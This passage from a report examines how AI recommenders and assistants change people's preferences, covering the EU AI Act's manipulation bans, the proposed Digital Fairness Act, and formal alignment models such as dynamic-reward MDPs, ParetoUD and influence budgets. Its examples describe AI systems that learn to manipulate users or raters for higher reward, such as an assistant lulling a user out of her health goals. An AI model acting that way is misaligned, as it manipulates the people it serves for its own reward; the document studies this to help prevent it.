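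A test that examines one choice at a time may miss the cafeteria's influence. Every option remains available, and each visitor chooses freely in the usual sense, but the arrangement around her keeps changing in response to her choices. Such rearrangement is not necessarily wrong. A diabetic who asked for help might be glad of a cafeteria that learned to keep her away from the desserts. Her meta-preference and her knowledge of the arrangement make the difference, not the amount of personalization alone.

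Faraoni also says that AI systems have very accurate information about each person's biases. The experiments on matching messages to personality suggest more modest abilities, and a recommender can change someone without such information. A court that required proof that the system had targeted a weakness might struggle to find that proof in software that only predicts clicks.

The court would also have to decide what counts as a weakness. An assistant that pretends to be hurt when a user leaves clearly exploits her sympathy. An assistant that is just good company appeals to her need for companionship, but friends meet that need too, and it would be strange to call it a defect in her decision-making. Faraoni's other condition, that the influence be hidden, would not resolve the question either, because a user may know that a chatbot is designed to be friendly and still become attached to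 it.

Another approach is to rely on specific laws instead of a general right. Judge Pettiti, who agreed that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom, suggested this in his separate opinion in the 1993 case. He thought believers should be free to try to convert people unless they used coercion or manipulative techniques, and that vague offences left too much to a court's subjective assessment. He preferred precise criminal provisions on coercion and the protection of minors, alongside ordinary laws such as those on misrepresentation. Legislators who follow his advice have to describe the forbidden techniques themselves, as the EU has tried to do in the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative systems.

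## European Union rules against manipulative and addictive design

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that manipulate or deceive people, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups. Both bans have applied since February 2025. They bind companies directly, so nobody has to persuade a court to apply to companies a right written to protect people from the state. Companies that breach either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

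### What the AI Act bans

An authority that wants to apply Article 5(1)(a) has to show four things:

- Technique: the system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Distortion: the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or somebody designed it to.
- Impaired decision: it does this by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
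- Harm: the result is significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

The Act does not define the techniques, but the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give examples. A system uses a subliminal technique if it flashes images too briefly for viewers to notice. It is manipulative if it causes serious harm by playing background sounds that make people anxious or by tailoring messages to one person's weaknesses. A chatbot is deceptive if it imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone.

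The word "purposefully" seems to require that somebody meant to manipulate, which would exclude nearly every system that accidentally learns to influence its users. Under the guidelines' broader reading, the word also covers systems that pick up manipulative techniques nobody wanted, for example because manipulating the people who rate their answers gets them better ratings. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to manipulate in this way. The broader reading is sensible, but it fits the wording awkwardly, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether it is correct.

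The guidelines exclude ordinary persuasion from the ban. Personalised recommendations count as persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have some control over it. An influence can still be unlawful when people are aware of it, because the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The provider of a companion chatbot therefore could not defend the chatbot's pleading by pointing out that the user knew it was a machine.

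Harm is the hardest element of the ban to show for a feed. The relevant factors in the guidelines are how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the affected people are. According to the preamble, harm may accumulate over time, which makes it easier to show for systems that work through thousands of small selections. But a change in taste is not obviously a harm. In one of the guidelines' examples, a music service detects its listeners' moods and picks songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The service falls outside the ban because its users are only listening to music.

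In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The guidelines treat this as lawful under Article 5(1)(a) because it does not cause significant harm, even if quitting causes discomfort and stress. Most users presumably want to quit, so their meta-preferences would support the same conclusion, but the guidelines base it on the lack of harm. A system could apparently use a hidden method to change what someone wants without breaching this ban, as long as the new preference was harmless.

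Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way. This test is easier to meet in one respect, because it requires neither a forbidden technique nor an impaired decision. The guidelines' examples include a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing compulsively. They also warn that chatbots that simulate emotions can foster unhealthy attachments in children.

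This provision gives adults less protection. It does not list loneliness or gullibility, so regulators would usually have to use Article 5(1)(a) against a chatbot that singled out gullible users. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 would have covered people's known or predicted personality traits, but the final law left these out.

No authority appears to have published a decision that applies either ban to a recommender or an assistant. The most prominent action against a feed's design was brought under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached that law, partly because endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge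 them. TikTok's parent company could be fined up to 6% of global turnover.

### Behaviour and preferences

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* identified a gap in the Act's 2023 draft, which banned only the distortion of behaviour. A system could distort someone's preferences long before they led to a harmful act.

Suppose a man grows fond of betting videos over the spring because of what a feed shows him. In the autumn he opens an account with a bookmaker and loses his savings. He did nothing harmful in the spring, and he may have fully understood the odds when he placed his bets. An authority would have to show that the feed had impaired a decision he made months later on the bookmaker's website.

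The paper proposed also prohibiting systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" the preferences of a person or group. It offered definitions to make this enforceable. A system manipulates purposefully if it has an incentive to change someone, acts as though it intended to, and does so covertly, meaning that the person is unaware of the specific ways it is trying to change them.

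Intent here does not require a human-like mind. A system intends an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, and benefits from it. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained had alternatives to polarizing its users and benefited from polarizing them. But it only estimated future clicks and did not separately represent anyone's opinions, so whether it could "recognise" a changed opinion is debatable. A short-sighted feed that changes its users as a by-product would almost certainly not meet the definition.

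The final text of Article 5 does not include the amendment. It still refers to behaviour and decisions, but not preferences. The preamble mentions people's autonomy and free choice, which a court could use to interpret the ban broadly, but a preamble cannot add a prohibition that the article lacks.

The amendment would have closed the gap, but it would have required a baseline for preferences. The existing ban also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but only for a decision. A company can measure its effect on decisions by showing two versions of a page to similar customers and counting how many buy. It would have to follow them for months to learn whether it had changed their tastes, and it would still not know which group's tastes were distorted.

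The effect would also have depended on whether the harm requirement applied to preferences. If it did, most changes of taste would have remained lawful. Otherwise, a perfume company's AI-generated advertisements might have been illegal for changing people's preferences, which is a long-standing aim of perfume advertising.

### The average consumer

Much of the wording of Article 5(1)(a) comes from consumer law. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken. The directive does not require significant harm, so it is considerably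 broader than the AI Act's ban.

In law, the average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. An authority does not have to find anyone whom the practice actually misled. In a 2024 case about an Italian lender that offered loans and insurance together, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can affect even the average consumer. The authority must still show that the practice could materially distort that consumer's behaviour. When a practice targets a particular group, the test uses an average member of that group.

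Personalisation makes this yardstick awkward to use, for the same reason that German media reviewers have to look beyond the average child.

The test also takes the consumer's preferences as given. Suppose the viewer whom a feed has taught to prefer clips to documentaries now cancels her documentary subscription, knowing what it costs and what she will miss. The feed caused this decision, since she would otherwise have kept the subscription. But the test also requires that the feed impair her ability to make an informed decision, and that ability is intact. Better information would not change her mind, because she now prefers clips.

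A lawyer could reply that the ability to decide includes the ability to question one's own tastes, which is close to how Britz understands autonomy. The wording might allow that reading, but an authority relying on it would need evidence that the feed had weakened people's ability to question their tastes. Consumer authorities are more used to gathering evidence about misleading prices and hidden fees.

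In 2023 Karina Grisse, a German private-law scholar, examined how recommenders affect private autonomy, a person's freedom to arrange her own legal affairs, for example by making contracts. She does not regard influencing decisions as manipulation in itself, since people need help finding their way through large amounts of information. In her view, recommenders become manipulative when they work opaquely and target weaknesses in decision-making, so that a person no longer forms her will autonomously. This test allows useful recommendations, and it explains why an authority should look for a specific method before condemning a feed. It does not cover a feed that changes someone's tastes by showing her things she enjoys, without targeting a particular weakness.

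Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, is more suspicious of the preferences themselves. Recommenders rely on proxies for what people want, such as clicks, and the companies that pay for recommendations want sales or advertising revenue. We should therefore expect the software to favour lucrative preferences, and so help produce the preferences it is supposed to detect. She calls these incentives perverse because people expect a recommender to adapt to them, but it steers them towards what is profitable.

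Grisse and Hildebrandt can both be right, because a feed may use no manipulative technique on any given evening and still help create the tastes it serves. Hildebrandt makes a stronger case for expecting this effect than for how often it occurs. She rejects requests for data that would prove her point because data are not the same as what they represent. This is a fair warning against treating clicks as preferences, but experiments that assign people different feeds can test at least part of her claim without doing so. These experiments have so far found mostly small effects on attitudes.

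Hildebrandt's remedy is to change companies' incentives. She points out that legislation creates a "choice architecture" for companies, much as a website or cafeteria does when it arranges options for customers, by making some designs more expensive or risky than others. She hoped that data protection law would limit how companies target people, and that the AI Act would make them document the reliability of high-risk recommenders. But the final AI Act does not generally treat commercial feeds as high-risk. The European Parliament wanted to include those of the largest social media platforms, and the final law dropped them.

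In *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Fassiaux (2023) reached a related conclusion about EU law as a whole, finding that newer rules protect consumers' autonomy in some ways but address long-term effects too little. Some of the effects that worry him, such as changes in how people pass on their culture, could take generations to appear, so no consumer test that looks at transactions would detect them.

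### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. It would keep the general test of unfairness and add rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation. Its stated reasons include consumers' mental and physical wellbeing, not only their finances. The Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions on it.

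Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms and with large exceptions. Article 10 would cover every business with an online interface, so it should reach companies that sell access to assistants. It is less clear whether a chatbot's flattering reply is part of how a company "operates" its interface. The word "otherwise" also suggests that the drafters see manipulation as one way of distorting economic behaviour, which would bring back the directive's focus on decisions.

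A blacklist attached to Article 10 would ban ten practices in all circumstances, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Like New York's list of banned chatbot features, the blacklist is easy to check and obey. It protects decisions that people have already made or are about to make, but has little to do with how they came to want something.

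Another provision, Article 3(3), comes closer to the problem of preference change. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that it would make clear that continuing to use a service is itself a transactional decision. Consumer law would then clearly apply to someone who watches one more video and buys nothing. An authority could ask whether autoplay distorted the decision to keep watching. But because it would still be examining such decisions, it could miss a gradual change in what the viewer enjoys.

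The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's situation as well as from belonging to a category. The benefit depends on how courts interpret "gravity". Loneliness makes some people more receptive to a companion chatbot, but a judge might find ordinary loneliness too mild, much as the Strasbourg judges found that Anastassia Zounara's distress did not call for special protection.

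Article 12 of the Commission's proposal would prohibit advertising based on profiles of people whom the company knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, or on sensitive data such as health or religion. It does not include a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out was part of the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment.

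The Act would also regulate AI agents that act on people's behalf, for example by shopping for them. Such agents raise a difficulty for consumer law, which usually depends on whether a seller misled a buyer. If an agent keeps ordering what its user liked last year, no seller has deceived anyone, and the user may not have made a decision. Her old preferences still determine what the agent buys, which is a form of preference lock-in. A useful rule would let users see which preferences their agents are acting on and correct them. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well when they use agents.

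Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so an authority would not have to prove that the breach distorted the average consumer's behaviour. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate using powers from a parallel reform and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. For cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Companies would have 12 months to comply once the Act entered into force.

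### Addictive features and the off switch

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) observes that "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies would mostly have to let people switch these features off.

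Article 17 covers a pattern of use rather than a single purchase, so it comes closer to addressing the formation of preferences than anything else in the proposal. A habit that someone cannot easily break is at least closely related to a changed preference. But like the KIDS Act's rule on compulsive use, Article 17 could miss a change of taste in someone who uses a feed only moderately.

ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category of addictive design. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use would raise the question of whether books and television are addictive too.

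The second objection is stronger than the first. Legislators don't need a diagnosis to act against a feature that keeps people online longer than they intend, just as they don't need one to regulate doorstep selling. But judging use "excessive" requires a standard. The objection is much weaker if each user sets their own standard, which is a good reason to rely on user controls.

Controls also let a person who enjoys autoplay keep it, and they let her act on a meta-preference, such as the wish to watch less than she tends to. Fassiaux wants consumers to be able to adjust the recommendations and chatbots they use, because this makes them active participants and not just recipients. An off switch also means that a regulator does not have to prove how a feature affects people in general.

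Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the proposal leaves people to protect themselves against practices that companies design, test and profit from. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that the Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly out of concern for business models and consumer experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. These respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what Europeans in general want, but it does show that many supporters of regulation wanted stronger rules than those proposed.

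She also fears a repeat of the cookie banner, the notice websites use to ask permission to track visitors. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) makes the same comparison. A 2020 study that Fassiaux cites suggests the concern is reasonable. It found that only 11.8% of websites using the five leading consent tools met the minimum legal requirements for consent.

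The enforcement of cookie rules shows that controls can change what people do, provided that a regulator polices how they work. The French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could not refuse cookies as easily as accept them. The authority relied on studies in which fewer people consented once the first screen had a button to refuse everything. An off switch three menus deep would achieve little, but the blacklist's ban on complicated refusals may help prevent such designs.

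Even a prominent switch offers limited protection against preference change, because the people whom a feature has changed most may see no reason to use the switch. Using it also may not undo changes that have already happened, as the experiment with X's feed suggests.

This is a better argument for opt-in than the consultation figure. If the features are off when someone opens an account, the company has to ask her before they can affect her, so her answer reflects preferences they did not produce. With an opt-out, she decides after the features may already have changed her preferences. Opt-in has drawbacks, since some people will never discover a feature they would have liked, and a company may ask again every week until they agree. The ban on repeated requests to reverse a decision would limit this pressure.

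Domínguez de Olazábal also asks which rule prevails when a feature that Article 17 allows with an off switch might be manipulative under Article 10. The proposal is unclear on this. If the switch became a defence, companies could keep a manipulative feature on for everyone who had not found the setting. Legislators could prevent this by stating that compliance with Article 17 does not make an otherwise unfair practice lawful.

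## Tests and models of acceptable preference change from alignment research

European law mostly regulates features and decisions. It does not settle when a change in what someone wants is acceptable in itself, a question some alignment researchers have tried to answer. In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) starts from the claim that human values are malleable. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the overview of her essays, she asks developers to build systems that neither change people's values illegitimately nor stop people from changing their own values legitimately.

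*Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it comes about. It does not judge whether the new value is better, because a change in values also changes the standard by which a person judges it. Under this account, a change is illegitimate when the person cannot direct the process and correct its course, or when something significantly impedes their ability to do so.

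Three of her examples end with someone who loves jazz. Daniel sleeps through part of a concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks and eventually loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender shows them a lot of videos about it, and Finley becomes obsessed within weeks.

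Daniel could have stopped whenever he liked, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to stop. Finley's case has elements of both. Finley did not set out to love jazz, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing for commercial reasons, but it used nothing like the cult's methods. The test is therefore least decisive for recommender systems, where a regulator would most need it.

Like ODIHR's criterion of remaining control, the test has the advantage of not needing a baseline. An investigator could check whether Finley's feed changes when Finley asks for less jazz.

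Irreversible choices are harder to assess. People who have a child usually come to want different things, and they cannot undo the decision a year later. If their original decision gave them enough control, Elsa's decision to join the cult might seem to have given her enough too. One could reasonably reply that the cult went on to weaken her judgment, but then the test must also cover how well a person can think while she is changing.

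Ammann also counts preventing a legitimate change as a harm. One of her arguments, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they should keep the freedom to change their minds. She expects AI systems to hinder such changes through value collapse, an idea she adapts from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people measure something they value, they pay attention to what the measure covers and gradually stop noticing the rest.

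If a company uses AI to screen job applicants, the software will find people who fit the written criteria, but a human reader might have noticed an unusual applicant and realized that the criteria were missing something. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a user's known values could keep him from discovering new values. Both effects are plausible, though nobody has shown how often they occur in AI systems.

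### Sour grapes and the history of a preference

Philosophers studied this problem long before recommender systems existed. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that a person stops wanting what she cannot have through a process she neither notices nor controls. He contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately learns to want what is available.

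People can form adaptive preferences, which adjust to the options available, without anyone manipulating them. If a platform rarely shows long documentaries, a viewer may stop missing them. Her satisfaction is then weak evidence that the platform serves her well. But adaptation is often sensible. If a man loses his sight and comes to prefer music to films, it would be odd to call his new preference defective.

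According to Franklin and colleagues, the philosopher Ben Colburn argues that hidden influences interfere with autonomy because they leave a person with a preference whose origin she cannot correctly understand. Subliminal influence and induced addiction therefore fail his test, while learning and character planning pass. Finley would again fall in between. They know that they love jazz because they watched many videos about it, but they may not know why the platform showed them so many.

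In the early 1990s John Christman made a preference's history central to his account of autonomy. Roughly, a preference is a person's own if she did not resist how she acquired it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention, provided that nothing had disabled her capacity to reflect. The account handles ordinary upbringing well, because most people who learn how they acquired traits such as their accent do not object.

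The account works less well for a feed, because a user who is asked whether she objects will judge by the tastes the feed gave her. Christman's condition about reflection excludes drugs and brainwashing, but a feed can leave her ability to reflect intact and still change what she cares about when she reflects.

### Preferences about preferences

Another proposal is to let each person decide which changes are acceptable. Franklin and colleagues distinguish what someone wants her preferences to be from how she wants to acquire them, and call the latter a preference-change preference. This report counts both as meta-preferences. A man may want to enjoy exercise and still object if an app brings this about by making him ashamed of his body.

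Franklin and colleagues object to replacing such statements with an ideal, such as what the person would want with full information and plenty of time to think, because the choice of ideal conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people believe that their truest preferences emerge when they are emotional, not when they are calmly weighing facts, and a designer who privileges calm reflection rejects their view. Franklin and colleagues would still balance meta-preferences against ordinary ones, so that a faint wish to be different does not automatically override a strong desire.

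The most serious objection is that a system can shape meta-preferences too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned to maximize her future satisfaction, and it can do that better by soothing her worries than by nagging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of how the assistant treated her.

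Her approval is a meta-preference that the assistant produced. The assistant may also have influenced whether she approves of that approval, and so on at every further level.

A company could stop the regress by recording what Alice wants before she starts using the product. But that would hold her to her past preferences, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had good reason to resist. The company could instead rely on facts about the process, such as whether the assistant hid information from her or ignored her attempts to change course. This seems better because such facts do not depend on her current preferences, though people still have to agree on which processes are fair.

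The regress also applies to everyone. Nobody chose the values with which they first judged their other values, yet we still think some adults run their own lives. So meta-preferences still have some value as evidence, but the objection does mean that a company cannot rely on them alone once its product has had time to affect them.

### A model in which the person changes

To compare such rules precisely, Carroll and colleagues extended the standard mathematical model of a system that acts over time, the Markov decision process. The standard version has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what happens next, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds the person:

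M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of situations outside the person, such as the videos available.
- Θ is the set of states that the person's mind could be in. Each state θ includes everything that affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T gives the probability of each new situation and each new state of mind, given the current ones and the system's action.
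- R_θ is the score that a person in state θ gives to a step.

T covers the person's mind as well as her surroundings, so the system's actions can change how she scores later steps. The same step can have several scores because R depends on θ. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

In their simplest case, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first conspiracy video −100, but once it has converted him he scores later ones +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment, converting him raises the total whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The system should never show him such a video if it uses his original scoring throughout, but should keep showing them if it uses his new scoring.

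### Ten steps

In a smaller, invented example, a system interacts with a woman over ten steps. If it leaves her tastes alone, she scores every step 5. If it uses the first step to change her tastes, she scores that step 0. She then scores each of the other nine steps 8 by her new tastes, but would have scored each of them 2 by her original tastes.

| Who does the scoring | Left alone | Influenced |
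|---|---|---|
| Her self at the time | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 8 = 72 |
| Her original self | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 |

The system should influence her if it uses her preferences at the time, because influencing her scores 72 and leaving her alone scores 50. If it uses her original preferences, it should leave her alone, because influencing her then scores only 18.

The first result depends on the number of steps. Over H steps, influence earns 8(H − 1) and restraint earns 5H, so influence scores higher when H is 3 or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible selves and a one-way change. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that scores each step by the self she has at that step has an incentive to influence her once it plans far enough ahead.

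If the system influences her by getting her hooked on betting videos, it seems right to score the result by her original preferences, and the 72 seems to measure how thoroughly the system has captured her.

Suppose instead that the system is teaching her to love music. It starts with an hour of string quartets, which baffles her. Her original self would have found the later concerts tedious and given them 2, but she now loves them and gives them 8. The numbers are all the same as in the betting example, so the rule that protected her from betting videos also prevents her from learning to love music.

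Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind one of their examples, and conclude that the formal structure of a case may not contain enough information to identify the right objective. A test therefore needs facts that the scores leave out, such as whether she asked for the lessons, understood how they might affect her, and could have quit.

### Eight ways to keep score

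Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, most of which resemble ones in earlier research. The table applies them to the ten steps, on the assumptions that her tastes would have stayed the same without the system and that her changed self also scores the first step 0.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Result over the ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her self at each step | Influence, 72 to 50 |
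| Final reward | The self she ends up with, for every step | Influence, 72 to 50 |
| Initial reward | Her original self | Leave alone, 50 to 18 |
| Natural shifts reward | The self she would have been without the system | Leave alone, 50 to 18 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her self at each step, with no influence on her tastes allowed | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Her current self, for the next step only | Leave alone, 5 to 0 |
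| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each with a veto | Leave alone, because her original self objects |

None of the objectives can distinguish the music lessons from the betting videos, because each is given the same numbers for both. Across a wider set of examples, each objective either encouraged influence that seems objectionable or was too cautious to be practical.

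Developers already use rough versions of some of these objectives without having chosen between them. A recommender that plans ahead to maximize total clicks roughly optimizes real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's taste at the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback roughly optimizes final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. The same method can approximate a different objective depending on how a developer applies it.

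Initial reward has odd consequences even for someone who wants to stay as she is. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. Under initial reward, a system should push him into poetry and keep him there, although this changes him and makes him miserable. Similarly, if Bob already believes in conspiracies when a company records his preferences, the system should keep him believing in them and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Recording his preferences again may not help, because he may ask for more of the same.

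A system that looks only one step ahead avoids some kinds of influence on users but causes others. For example, a clickbait headline earns a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A short-sighted system would keep using such headlines, while one with a longer horizon could learn that they aren't worthwhile in the long run. This was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

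The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a course of action only if every self the person could become finds it at least as good as the system doing nothing. From the permitted options, it then selects one where no alternative is better for some selves without being worse for others. The music lessons could pass if they were more fun for a beginner. Her original self would have to score each of the nine later steps at least 50 ÷ 9, or about 5.6, instead of 2.

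This is a reasonable rule for a cautious teacher, but it gives a veto to possible selves whose judgment nobody would otherwise trust. If Elsa could become a cult member who thinks leaving is a disaster, that possible self can block a system from helping her leave. Kanwal and Tran also point out that doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so in practice it would probably often recommend inaction.

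Averaging over the selves would avoid vetoes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In the ten-step example, suppose her changed self would score a life without the influence at 3 a step, or 30 in total. If w is the weight on her changed self, influence wins when

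18(1 − w) + 72w > 50(1 − w) + 30w

which happens when w is above about 0.43. A designer who set the weight at 0.5 would allow the music lessons and the betting videos, and one who set it at 0.4 would forbid both. The rule also counts the wishes of a changed self who will exist only if the system goes ahead.

Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system knows everyone's possible preferences and how they change. Real systems don't, but the assumption strengthens the result, because choosing an objective is hard even with that knowledge. They suspect there may be no definitive notion of the best behaviour when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. The model cannot currently represent a person scoring a change in herself directly, so they also suggest adding meta-preferences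 to it.

### Influence budgets

Kanwal and Tran take it for granted that AI systems will change people and propose limiting how much. They compare a person's preferences under the system with her preferences under a baseline:

Δ(t) = distance between her expected preferences at time t with the system and under the baseline

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is the total budget for influence over the whole period, and δ is the limit at each step.

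Suppose a viewer would choose short clips over documentaries on 20% of evenings if her feed did not influence her. With the feed, that share rises by 2 percentage points a month and reaches 40% after ten months. The monthly distances from 20% are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 points, which add up to 110. If the budget is 150 and the monthly limit is 25, the feed passes.

A second feed moves her to 40% in the first month and keeps her there. Her monthly distances from the baseline add up to 200, so the feed exceeds the budget, but it passes the monthly limit because she is never more than 20 points away. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as the largest shift allowed in a single step, but their formula caps how far she is from the baseline at any moment. To limit the speed of change, they would have to compare each month with the one before.

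Over a long enough period, a fixed total budget rules out every lasting change, however small or welcome, because it counts the change again every month. If a feed moves someone by 5 points and she stays there, that shift uses up a budget of 150 points after 30 months, and the system would then have to move her back or break the limit. Meanwhile, a huge obsession that lasts one weekend uses little of the budget. A budget that counted each shift once would avoid this.

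Averages can also hide influence. If a feed is equally likely to push a moderate user left or right, her expected position stays in the middle, so the measured distance may be zero. A regulator would want to compare the whole spread of outcomes.

All of this requires measuring preferences repeatedly for months, with and without the system. A company could estimate the baseline by giving a randomly chosen group a different product for the whole period. It would also have to decide which of passing wants, goals, commitments and values to measure, and how to weight them against each other. Kanwal and Tran suggest several distance formulas for different kinds of data, including one that compares what people would choose in a fixed situation.

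The choice of measure can decide whether a product passes a test. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on assistants fine-tuned to people's preferences, participants' rankings of responses did not entirely match their ratings, and their behaviour differed even more from both. A company could stay within an influence budget if it measured ratings but exceed the same budget if it measured behaviour.

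Somebody also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran think it should depend on the setting, and might be minimal intervention for some products and a human tutor for an educational one. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, because helping that person may require a large change. They don't specify the baseline or the sizes of B and δ, and they acknowledge that these are partly moral choices.

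A company that chose its own baseline could pick last year's feed and measure almost no influence. A regulator would not profit from a lenient baseline, but it would have to decide what counts as normal development, a kind of judgment about adults that the Federal Constitutional Court distrusted. Letting users choose the baseline works only if they do so before the product has affected them.

Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with four other constraints. A system should avoid creating conflict between a person's wants and her deeper commitments, and at the end, she should endorse the whole course of events. The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints meta-preferences, although designers can impose them on a user who has never expressed them.

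Endorsement at the end has the same weakness as final reward, since Alice would by then endorse her unhealthy diet. The other constraints help. If the assistant had soothed Alice by telling her that fast food was harmless, it would have made her beliefs less accurate. If it had just been good company while she ordered, only the influence budget and the conflict with her commitment to her health would count against it. Her sense of that conflict would fade as she stopped caring about her health.

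### Removing the incentive to influence

A budget limits every change a system causes, whether or not the system gains from it. One of the researchers behind the 2022 penalty for recommenders urged more attention to the difference between changes a system gains from and changes it doesn't, in a comment on *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*.

According to the reply, a system could learn to change people for its own benefit even at a benevolent company, because nobody can yet write down which changes are legitimate. The essay's author agreed that the distinction matters but thought it could mislead. If companies hand more and more decisions to AI, the economy as a whole might shift people's values in profitable directions without any single system planning it.

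Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences, without limiting how much those preferences change. They call part of the world delicate if designers would struggle to say what they want for it and a system could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Rewarding a system for encouraging the right beliefs would require designers to rank people's beliefs, which may itself be unethical.

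Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, they use a causal diagram to find the path that leads from a system's action, through a person's preferences, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove that path by scoring each action as if her preferences had developed the way they would have after a default action:

score of a = U(a, Z_d)

Here a is the action, d is the default action, and Z_d stands for the preferences she would have had after the default. The system still gets credit for everything else the action achieves.

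In the ten-step example, the influence now scores 0 for the first step and 2 for each later step. The calculation holds her tastes at their original level, so the system has no incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat this method as similar to natural shifts reward, and it also blocks the music lessons.

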